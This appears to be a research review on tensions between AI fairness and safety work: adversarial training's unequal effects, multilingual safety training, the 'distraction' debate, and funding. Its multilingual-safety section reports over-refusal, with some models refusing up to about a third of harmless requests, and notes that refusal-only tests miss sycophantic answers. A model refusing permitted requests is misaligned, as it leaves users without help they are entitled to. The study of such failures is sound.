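*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that other fairness rules can make a group's representation worse over time if they don't equalise what drives people away. For example, suppose a bank approves the same share of applicants from two groups but makes more wrong decisions about one of them. If wrong decisions make customers leave, the bank could still lose more customers from that group.

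Hashimoto and colleagues warn that their method is unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the people it protects may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination. They also identify a conflict with another kind of robustness. Suppose 2 percent of a speech recogniser's training recordings produce very high losses. These recordings may come from people with a rare accent, or from a saboteur who uploaded false transcripts. Discarding the recordings would protect the system from a saboteur but fail people with the accent, while giving the recordings extra weight would help those people but let a saboteur do more damage. In 2018 the researchers considered it an open question whether any method could both resist sabotage and serve such speakers without knowing which recordings came from whom.

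### Training against attack

*Adversarial training* teaches a model to withstand altered inputs by including them in its training. Its goal looks similar to that of group DRO:

min_θ E[max_‖δ‖≤ε ℓ(θ; (x + δ, y))]

Here δ is the attacker's change to the input, and ε is the largest change allowed. Group DRO takes the maximum over groups, whereas adversarial training takes it over changes to each input and then averages the results over all inputs. A model can therefore do well on the adversarial training objective while performing much worse on one group than on the others.

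In 2020, two teams found that this happened with images. Both used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories with equal numbers in each. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, report these error rates:

| | Cats | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images, ordinary training | 11.3% | 1.8% |
| Normal images, adversarial training | 34.8% | 6.1% |
| Images under attack, ordinary training | 100% | 100% |
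| Images under attack, adversarial training | 82.7% | 34.3% |

Adversarial training lowered the model's accuracy on normal images by 23.5 points for cats but only 4.3 for cars. It also gave cat images much less protection against attacks. A shortage of cat images could not explain these differences, because each category had the same number of images.

Xu and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation, which can be illustrated with a simplified example using invented numbers. Suppose a model gives each image a single score. Cars average −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and cats average 2 with a standard deviation of 2, so cats' scores vary more. The model labels every image that scores above a cut-off as a cat, and a cut-off of −0.34 produces the fewest errors overall. Then suppose an attacker can shift any score by 1 in the wrong direction. In the worst case, cars average −1 and cats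 average 1, and the best cut-off moves to 0.24, further into the cats' range.

| Errors | Cars | Cats | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, old cut-off | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| No attack, new cut-off | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.1% |
| Attack, old cut-off | 25.5% | 25.1% | 25.3% |
| Attack, new cut-off | 10.8% | 35.2% | 23.0% |

The new cut-off lowers the average error under attack, which is the purpose of adversarial training, but it raises the error for cats whether or not anyone attacks. In the actual experiment, cats did gain some protection against attacks.

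Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found accuracy gaps between categories across many datasets and types of network, and adversarial training tended to widen them. Mostly the same categories did badly each time, probably because they resemble others, as cats resemble dogs. The team tried to narrow the gaps by giving more weight, after each round of training, to any category with below-average accuracy. Under attack, this cut the gap between the worst category and the average from more than 30 points to about 15. That category gained about 7 points of accuracy, but the average fell from 48.8 to 40.2 percent.

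### From cats to people

Gaps between image categories such as cats and cars are weak evidence about unequal treatment of people, because those categories are what the model predicts, whereas a person's sex or ethnicity usually is not. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) tested data about people directly. They used 45,222 records from Adult Income, an old but common dataset, and trained models to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The models' input left out sex, though fields such as occupation and marital status can partly reveal it. The attacks altered numerical fields such as age and working hours.

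The researchers compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a limit on the difference between men's and women's predicted chances of a high income. Their simpler model gave these results:

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack (average of high and low earners) | 64.1% | 71.9% | 67.3% |
| How much more often it predicts high income for men, no attack | 19.0 points | 18.5 points | 9.1 points |
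| The same gap under attack | 23.9 points | 19.2 points | 9.2 points |
| How much more often it recognises men who do earn a lot, no attack | 12.2 points | 17.3 points | −3.0 points |

With adversarial training, attacks did not widen the gap between men's and women's rates of high-income predictions much, but the original gap stayed almost the same. The limit halved the gap, mostly because the model predicted a high income for fewer men. Without an attack, men's rate fell by 8.4 points and women's rose by about 1. Whether this is an improvement depends on what people want from fairness. If the predictions decided who got a loan, many men would lose one and few women would gain one.

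By the measure in the last row of the table, however, adversarial training seems to have widened the gap, and the limit slightly reversed it. These figures are imprecise because the researchers trained each model only three times and the results varied by several points. Still, the same model can look fairer on one measure and less fair on another, so a claim that robustness training is "fair" means little without a stated measure.

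*To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023) provides evidence that robustness and fairness can support each other. Models trained to withstand attacks designed to make decisions less equal between groups also became better at withstanding attacks on accuracy. But *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) reviews work showing that some fairness corrections make decisions about underrepresented groups easier to attack. The corrections can leave more cases close to the line between two decisions, where a small alteration is enough to change the result.

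Recent work still finds gaps between categories after adversarial training. *FERD* (2025) calls them inevitable when developers improve only overall robustness, and *GF-Score* (2026), which offers a way to measure them, lists many proposed fixes. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) proposes a fix that combines the two methods. It applies distributionally robust optimisation to the categories during adversarial training, so that the model is trained to resist attacks with more weight on the categories where it does worst.

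Some newer methods narrow gaps without lowering average accuracy. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that accuracy rose in all ten categories tested, including from 62.5 to 71.6 percent on cats and from 91.4 to 92.1 percent on cars, which was already the best category. This test involved no attacks. *FairSAM* (2025) examined poor-quality images, which hospitals are more likely to encounter than deliberate attacks. Some existing methods performed well on such images overall but left larger gaps between demographic groups. On degraded chest X-rays, the new method had the highest accuracy of those tested, about 80 percent, and the smallest gap between the sexes, about 0.3 points.

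Making a model fairer does not always reduce its average accuracy, and robustness work can also improve fairness. But developers usually have to build the fairness goal into the training and check results for each group separately. A funder who pays for robustness alone has little reason to expect fairness to improve.

### Safety training in other languages

Developers use *safety training*, mostly in English, to teach language models to refuse harmful requests, which is part of robustness. Like adversarial training, it can have unequal benefits. *LSR* (2026), a study of West African languages, cites earlier research in which safety training cut harmful answers by about 45 percent in languages with plenty of digital text, but by only 20 percent in *low-resource* languages, which have little. If a model gave 100 harmful answers in each kind of language before the training, it would give 55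 and 80 afterwards, so speakers of both would be safer, but no longer equally safe.

A systematic review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), finds the same general pattern across many studies. The pattern matters because, according to *LSR*, organisations in Nigeria, Ghana and neighbouring countries already use advanced AI for health care, law and government without safety tests in the local languages.

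Newer models do not all follow the pattern. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, put 200 harmful requests to openly available models in English and in translation, covering 60 languages. They also tested harmless requests with very similar wording. Five of the models show how much the results vary:

| Model | Harmful requests answered, English | Harmful requests answered, translated | Harmless requests refused |
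|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 25.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |

A company that tested only in English would think Olmo much safer than Llama, but when the requests were translated, Olmo gave harmful answers more than twice as often as Llama. GPT-OSS was safe in nearly every language, but it refused almost a third of the harmless requests. Qwen did well on both measures here, so a model doesn't have to refuse harmless requests to be safe. On a second set of requests, however, Qwen refused 17 percent of the harmless ones.

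The refusal figures are probably too high, because safety experts who spoke the languages agreed with only 65 percent of the "harmless" labels in a sample they checked. The figures for harmful answers may also miss some dangers. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that most multilingual tests score only whether a model refuses. Suppose a user writes that herbal tea has cured her diabetes and she has stopped taking insulin, and the model congratulates her. The model had no request to refuse, but its answer could kill her. The paper also warns that testers can confuse bad grammar with bad behaviour in languages a model barely knows.

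The cost of closing the gap depends on its cause, which researchers are still working out. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared models' internal activity across languages and found that prompts in low-resource languages connect only weakly to what the models learned about harm in English. This suggests developers need more training data from those languages and cultures. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models often distinguish harmful from harmless requests internally but don't act on the distinction by refusing. The researchers improved safety by slightly adjusting the model's internal activity, without retraining it. If that works widely, protecting speakers of low-resource languages could cost little.

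More data also seems to help. Neuwinger and colleagues report that training models on their multilingual examples made the models more resistant to harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones. Such a project would suit both of the foundation's applicants because it fixes a weakness in the model's defences and gives people safer and more useful answers in their own language.

### Dialects, refusals and hidden bias

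Comparing languages doesn't show how models treat different speakers of the same language. An autocomplete system trained mostly on standard English works poorly for speakers of African-American English, and a model that is equally safe in English and Yoruba could still misread their dialect. Neuwinger and colleagues varied the language and cultural references of requests, but not the dialect or identity of the person asking.

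An overall refusal rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a model refuses 5 percent of harmless requests from 1,000 users who each make one. The 900 who write in the standard dialect get 27 refusals, a rate of 3 percent, while the 100 who write in another dialect get 23, a rate of 23 percent. This could happen if the model had learned to associate words from their dialect, or the name of their group, with abuse. To detect it, testers would need to send the same harmless request in both dialects and compare the refusals.

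It is harder to tell whether safety training removes a bias or only hides it. A model may refuse to say that women make worse engineers and still rank women's job applications lower. Asking for its opinion would not reveal the problem, but testing it on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name could. The work on low-resource languages gives further reason for caution, since it shows that a model can make the right distinction internally and still fail to act on it. A biased model might likewise keep a harmful association internally while avoiding openly expressing it.

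Interpretability, Krakovna's other shared problem, could help here. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, propose using safety researchers' methods for examining the inside of models to audit them for bias. They also propose a joint benchmark that would require a model both to resist attempts to get around its safeguards and to treat groups fairly, so a model could not pass by refusing every request from one group. But the benchmark's designers would still need to choose which groups and which kind of fairness to measure, and Rivas and Frank's results show how much those choices matter.

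### When an accurate system widens the gap

Even a system that passed all these tests could increase income inequality. Suppose a bank uses AI to decide on business loans. In group A, 60 percent of applicants would repay, and in group B only 30 percent would, because its members have less savings. In both groups, the system approves 90 percent of those who would repay and 10 percent of those who wouldn't. Its error rates are therefore equal across the groups, and suppose they stay equal under every attack and change in conditions.

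The bank approves 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 10 = 58 percent of applicants in group A, and 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 10 = 34 percent in group B. If each loan raises the borrower's yearly income by $1,000, applicants in A gain $580 on average and those in B gain $340, so group B, which started with less, falls further behind.

When error rates are equal across groups, better predictions widen the gap in approvals. In Rivas and Frank's notation, the gap is (π₀ − π₁)(TPR − FPR), where π₀ and π₁ are the shares of each group who would repay, TPR is the approval rate among people who would repay, and FPR is the approval rate among those who wouldn't. In the example, the gap is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 percentage points. A perfect system would approve everyone who would repay and nobody else, and the gap would grow to 30 points.

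The bank could instead require equal approval rates, but it would then have to refuse more people in A who would repay, or lend to more people in B who wouldn't, some of whom would end up in debt. Engineers can't remove this conflict by making the predictions more reliable, because the predictions correctly reflect an existing difference between the groups. Reducing that difference would require giving group B's members more savings or guaranteeing their loans.

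## Does talk of AI catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

Loan guarantees and hiring audits need political support, and people seldom support a remedy for a problem they have never heard of. According to the distraction hypothesis, talk of extinction makes that support harder to get. Crawford made this complaint in 2016, and a Nature editorial repeated it in 2023.

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, a research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender argue that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. AI already contributes to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination, they write, and software that manages workers deprives them of wages they are owed. They also write that AI companies publish pseudoscience that serves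 to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". In the summer of 2023, for example, AI executives met President Biden and promised to curb "the most significant sources of AI risks". Hanna and Bender call the promises toothless and think the phrase hinted at an apocalypse instead of naming real harms.

When Hinton left Google in May 2023 to warn about AI, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to recognise science fiction presented as science and to focus on today's problems. The Nation suggests that people are distracted because speculating about AI that escapes control helps them avoid thinking about AI that works as its owners intend.

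The hypothesis combines three claims, which need different evidence:

- Public concern: people who hear about extinction worry less about discrimination, job loss and other present harms.
- Agendas: news organisations and politicians spend less time on present harms because they spend more on extinction.
- Action: governments, companies and funders therefore do less about present harms.

Any of these could be true without the others. An editor might drop a story about hiring software to make room for one about superintelligence, while readers go on worrying about both. Price and Connelly call it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. That is a reasonable reply about public concern, but it doesn't apply to news coverage, where space is limited.

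### What headlines do to people's worries

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 participants, that tested whether talk of AI catastrophe reduces public concern about present harms. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to search the data for a convenient result. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part in more than one experiment.

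| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date (2024) | 1 February | 21 May | 13 June |
| Participants | 3,000 in the US | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | 4,800 in the US |
| Main ratings | Capability | Likelihood and impact | All three |

One group read five headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a short opening text. A second group read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style uniform, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

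Participants then rated several possible effects of AI. For "capability", they rated how likely AI was to cause an effect or be capable of causing it. For "likelihood", they judged whether the effect would occur within ten years, and for "impact", how significant it would be if it did. The researchers added the last two ratings because they realised the capability question might mix likelihood and impact together.

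Present harms remained the greater worry. In Study 3, all the groups considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones and AI more capable of causing them, but rated the impact of the two about equally. Reading about extinction did raise people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3.

The same headlines had these effects on ratings of *immediate* risks:

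| Rating of immediate risks | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (P < 0.005) | | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Capability (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 (P = 0.56) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

P is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The table gives values that Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests, because they registered 69 hypotheses. If all 69 effects were zero, unadjusted tests would produce three or four false positives on average.

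Six of the seven estimates are positive, so if anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about present harms, though most of the estimates could easily be zero. The one negative estimate is a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact in Study 2, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. This weakens the evidence against distraction, because perceived impact is where one would most expect distraction to appear. Someone who has just read about human extinction may still expect employers to use biased software but think it matters less by comparison.

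Study 3 did not reproduce the fall. Its 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which makes a fall as large as Study 2's unlikely among the Americans who took part. But the two results differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half of Study 2's participants were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement per type of risk, whereas Study 3's participants rated every statement. Either difference might explain the gap, or Study 2's result might be a fluke.

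The article's title is therefore a little stronger than the evidence justifies. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write more carefully that they found no *consistent* evidence of distraction.

### What five headlines cannot show

The participants read their headlines once, but in September 2026 Americans heard warnings of extinction for weeks from researchers who had resigned, company heads and the president. Repetition might reduce concern for other problems in a way that five headlines don't, or people might get used to the warnings.

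The participants could also give every risk a 10, because rating one risk highly took no space or money away from the others. Suppose a news site publishes ten stories about AI a month, two about extinction and eight about present harms. After a dramatic resignation, it publishes six about extinction and four about present harms. Its readers may worry about discrimination as much as before, but they won't read the four missing stories, one of which might have exposed discrimination by a company's hiring software. If the site instead adds four stories about extinction to its usual ten, its coverage of present harms doesn't shrink. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, because it added headlines about extinction without removing any others.

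Editors and legislators might also react differently from the public. Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction hypothesis using ratings of worry, which don't show whether people would act. They also asked people to support a petition for responsible AI development and, in Study 2, asked about support for AI policies, but their test doesn't rely on those answers. Someone could sign such a general petition out of concern about either catastrophe or present harms.

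### When worries compete

In 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that people should worry about what AI was already doing instead of about superintelligence. Scott Alexander replied in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that people hardly ever argue this way about other subjects. For example, he said, nobody writes that we should stop worrying about police brutality and worry about police faking evidence instead.

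Alexander borrows a distinction from economics. Two concerns can be *complements*, so that more of one increases demand for the other. Police brutality and faked evidence are probably complements, because publicity about either makes people more suspicious of the police. Two concerns can also be unrelated, like obstruction in Congress and new COVID variants, or they can be *substitutes*, so that more of one reduces demand for the other, as with butter and margarine. He finds it suspicious that near-term and long-term AI risk should be practically the only concerns anyone can name that are substitutes.

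In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's readers gave other examples of one worry displacing another. One recalled articles from early 2020 telling people to worry about flu instead of the new coronavirus. A British reader thought the later obsession with COVID had led people to put off having suspicious lumps examined until it was too late. Another suggested that worries compete only when one of them takes up a large share of everyone's attention, which superintelligence did not do in 2021. This is a good point, and it makes Alexander's essay less reassuring now that superintelligence gets more attention.

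People who worry about AI catastrophe and people who worry about present harms may be at odds even if their concerns are compatible. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, Alexander called short-term and long-term AI problems "naturally aligned" but admitted that he tends to put down research on narrow AI risks. A CNN interviewer asked Hinton why he had not spoken up in 2020, when Google fired Timnit Gebru, co-leader of its ethical AI team, after she raised concerns about present harms. He answered that her concerns were not "as existentially serious" as machines taking over. Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who quote him in The Boston Globe, asked people to avoid such rhetoric, although they had held fellowships at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the extinction statement.

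Psychologists use the term *finite pool of worry* for the idea that as people become more worried about one danger, they become less worried about others. Elke Weber made the idea well known in research on climate change. The pandemic provided a large natural test of it. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed people in Britain before and during the pandemic and found little sign that COVID had displaced their concern about climate change (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2021).

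There is a similar idea in research on *agenda-setting*, the influence of news coverage on which issues the public considers important. Jian-Hua Zhu's *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992) described agenda-setting as a zero-sum contest, in this case between the Gulf War, a recession and the federal budget deficit. The contest comes partly from how pollsters measure the importance of issues. If each person names the single most important problem and 40 percent name the war, at most 60 percent can name anything else, even if everyone is more worried about every issue than they were last year.

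Matthew Sisco and colleagues (2023) tested the two ideas separately in *Examining Evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses*. As COVID took up more attention in the news and on Twitter, climate change got less, but people who worried more about COVID did not worry less about the climate. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's results and suggests that the claim about agendas is more plausible than the one about public concern. The comparison with AI is imperfect because COVID and climate change are separate subjects with separate reporters, while a reporter who starts covering AI because of a warning about extinction may later write about hiring software.

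Internet activity in 2023 gives a rough indication of whether talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms. After interest in extinction surged that spring, Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose, and several prominent critics of catastrophe talk gained Twitter followers faster than before. These increases may instead reflect the release of GPT-4 in March, which raised interest in almost everything about AI. After controlling for general interest in AI, searches about extinction were associated with slightly fewer searches about copyright and AI ethics, more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and no clear change in most other topics. This comparison can't account for everything else that was happening, and it measures what people searched for, which may differ from what editors published.

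### After the summer of 2026

Public warnings about extinction were unusually prominent in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call to slow down. If such warnings displaced other worries, one might expect present harms to rank low among people's concerns in polls taken soon afterwards.

They did not. An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 American adults on 9–13 October asked which consequences of AI were a "high risk". As ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports, 73 percent chose hacking, 65 percent the loss of many jobs and 62 percent people losing the ability to make their own decisions. Economic inequality and extinction divided people by party:

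| Consider it a "high risk" | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| Human extinction | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |

The groups that worry more about inequality also worry more about extinction. Similarly, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in a mid-September poll, people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways. We would expect both patterns if each concern reinforced the other. But the concerns might instead share a cause, such as a general distrust of technology or of the people in charge of it, in which case increasing one would not affect the other.

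The share of Americans who fear extinction from AI depends heavily on how the question is worded, and an accurate report could put it at a third or at nearly three-quarters. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 percent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but only 38 percent were *very* concerned, close to ABC's 33 percent. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 63 percent of respondents in a mid-September Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

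Quinnipiac also made people choose between concerns, which Hoes and Gilardi did not. It found that 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. The CBS poll showed the same order. So even after an attack by rogue agents, Americans worried more about the people in control of AI. But the question doesn't cleanly separate catastrophe from present harms, since someone who fears an engineered plague would also choose human misuse.

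A poll taken in October can't show how much people would have worried about inequality after a summer with less frightening news. The closest thing to a comparison over time comes from Quinnipiac, which found in September that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, before the attack. CBS also describes widespread concern about jobs as long-standing. This evidence is rough, but it doesn't support the idea that months of frightening news had made people forget about ordinary harms. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports on an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which concern about work crossed party lines.

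Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that social media have encouraged a tendency to "escalate everything, because that gets attention", in politics and in the debate about AI. If he is right, a news story about extinction tends to get more attention than one about a faulty benefits system, whatever readers worry about most. The same tendency would favour exaggerated stories about job losses over careful ones, so present harms wouldn't always get less attention.

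### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Many proponents of the distraction hypothesis add that AI companies benefit from the distraction. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch. In December 1953, he writes, American tobacco executives decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research, and other industries copied them. He argues that AI executives have a new strategy. Even the nuclear industry always played down its risks, but AI executives direct attention to disasters their products might cause one day. In his view, this makes today's harms look small and lets the executives present themselves as the only people who can control the technology.

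His evidence is mostly a sequence of events. In March 2023 Musk and other executives called for a pause, but none of them paused. At the time, politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and documents from the American government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed.

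This shows that extinction entered the political agenda, but not that it displaced other concerns. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both appeared between the 2021 document and the 2023 speech, so politicians had another reason to revise their list of risks. To show displacement, Kayser-Bril would need to count how often officials talked about discrimination before and after extinction entered the agenda. He is also guessing about motives, as he partly admits. He thinks executives more likely noticed that the story was working than agreed on it in secret.

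Critics who make this accusation also disagree about how fear benefits companies. The Nation quotes David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, accusing Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. Kayser-Bril thinks fear helps companies escape rules. Both could be partly right if companies welcome rules that burden smaller rivals and resist those that limit their own products. Harding and Kirk-Giannini noticed such a pattern in 2023. Companies said they wanted regulation in theory but resisted proposals to limit training data or to give people recourse when companies took their data.

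Frightening stories about AI can also be good publicity for the companies that build it. Quanta Magazine (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a report on the model's training, failures and safety problems. The card contains a frightening story about the model's behaviour but omits the human prompts and interventions involved. Others then retell the story, and the public marvels at what AI can do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue more generally that talk of large-scale risk, "however sincere", may be little more than free advertising unless governments follow it with rules against both present and future harms.

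If the warnings are advertising, however, they have not won the public's trust. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that when a company tells people its technology could become vastly more powerful, they ask why it is racing to build it. Amodei, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, doubted that cheerful marketing would win back trust either, and said the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. He has an interest in how people judge his company's warnings. Polls of the general public also don't show whether the warnings impress investors and business customers, who may matter more to a company's income.

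Whether companies benefit is a separate question from whether present harms lose attention. The headlines in Study 1 apparently made people more worried about discrimination, and a company could gain publicity from a warning that had the same effect.

### From worry to action

Public worry about AI has led to demand for regulation. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In the ABC poll, two-thirds of respondents said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, as did 54 percent of Republicans. In the CBS poll, people who wanted the government to restrict AI were especially concerned about jobs, so people who fear unemployment and people who fear extinction may often share a general demand for regulation.

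A general demand to "regulate AI" still leaves politicians to decide what to do first. They could require safety tests for the most powerful models or audits of hiring software, and a senator who helped pass either could tell worried voters that she had acted. One of Alexander's readers contrasted philosophy students, who have time to discuss every worry, with Congress, where debating one bill takes time from others. If warnings about extinction persuaded the senator to start with the tests, the audits might wait for years, even though voters cared about discrimination as much as ever.

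## Do the two causes compete for money and people?

A foundation could pay for some of the senator's audits before the vote on them. Private donors give far more money for work on AI than they did two years ago, and much of the increase has gone to safety.

One of the main donors is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone to technical AI safety, security and *fieldbuilding* (recruiting and training people and helping new organisations start). Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that researches how to make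 AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

In October 2025 ten American foundations announced Humanity AI, a programme to give ordinary people more say over how AI develops. The MacArthur Foundation, a member, lists five areas for the programme: democracy, education, culture, work and security. Members make their own grants in these areas, and the programme's shared fund announced its first grants in May 2026. The grants listed in Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) include $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute, which works on accountability for AI's effects on labour and government, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Alex Hanna works. Of the $18 million, $10 million was for an open call later in the year.

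The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit, funds both causes. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, chair Bret Taylor promised money for jobs and for "AI resilience", which covers the safety of AI models, defences against biological threats and the effects of AI on children.

| Funder | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million | 2024 | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
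| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | 2025 | The same |
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion (on track) | 2026 | The same |
| Humanity AI | $500 million | Five years from autumn 2025 | Democracy, education, culture, work, security |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion | One year from early 2026 | Curing diseases, jobs, AI resilience, community programmes |

These totals aren't directly comparable. Humanity AI's $500 million is spread over five years, an average of $100 million a year, while Coefficient Giving's figure, about twice as large, is for 2026 alone. But Coefficient Giving counts commitments, which grantees may spend over several years. The categories also don't match the two causes, since Humanity AI's security area includes driverless cars, whose failures are a robustness problem. The table leaves out governments, universities and AI companies.

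### What crowding out would look like

Even a tenfold gap would not show that safety takes money from near-term harms. *Crowding out* happens when a rise in support for one cause makes support for another lower than it would otherwise have been. Imagine that donors triple their spending on safety from $100 million to $300 million. Here are three things that might happen to near-term harms (in millions of dollars):

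| | Last year | This year | This year if safety had not grown | Crowded out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding stays the same | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Funding grows, but by less than it would have | 20 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Funding falls because of a recession | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Safety takes money from work on near-term harms only in the case where funding for near-term harms grows. That result depends on the column for what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Researchers could estimate it by finding a rise in safety funding with an unrelated cause, such as a jump in the price of one donor's shares, and checking whether other organisations that rely on the same donor lose money compared with organisations that don't.

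Short of that, the best clue is where the money would otherwise have gone. Coefficient Giving's other big programmes include global health and farm animal welfare. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, asked its chief executive, Alexander Berger, about the criticism that it neglects American democracy. Berger replied that it does spend on the United States, but that it doesn't spend more partly because the country's problems are less neglected than others. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding AI safety, the money would probably go to global health or farm animal welfare before it went to hiring audits.

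His answer also suggests that one funder's spending on near-term harms could crowd out another's. A donor who looks for neglected problems has less reason to pay for hiring audits once Humanity AI does, so the audits could lose money even without any shift of funds to safety.

### A billion dollars for global health

Coefficient Giving's health grants provide a partial test of whether a funder that gives more to AI safety gives less to everything else. Its *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) announced money for programmes chosen by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to save and improve lives in poor countries. Seven months later, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) raised the amount more than fivefold, in the same year that Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments were on track to nearly triple.

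The previous year was similar. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that total giving rose by more than 50 percent in 2025, to over $1 billion. Subtracting the AI safety figures leaves growth of roughly 30 percent or more in everything else, although the totals are rounded and may count grants slightly differently.

Coefficient Giving also publishes a *bar*, the minimum good that each dollar must do for it to fund a health programme. Until July 2026 the bar was about 2,000x, meaning each dollar had to do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For health programmes, that meant providing a year of healthy life for $50. In July it lowered the bar to 1,000x, or $100 per year of healthy life. A vaccination programme that saves a year of healthy life for $80 would not have qualified in January but would now. If AI safety had been taking money from the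 health budget, we would expect the bar to have risen.

Expectations about AI even helped the health programmes a little. Coefficient Giving thinks that powerful AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so much richer that poor countries will need less charity later. That is a reason to spend a fixed health budget sooner, though doing so leaves less for later years.

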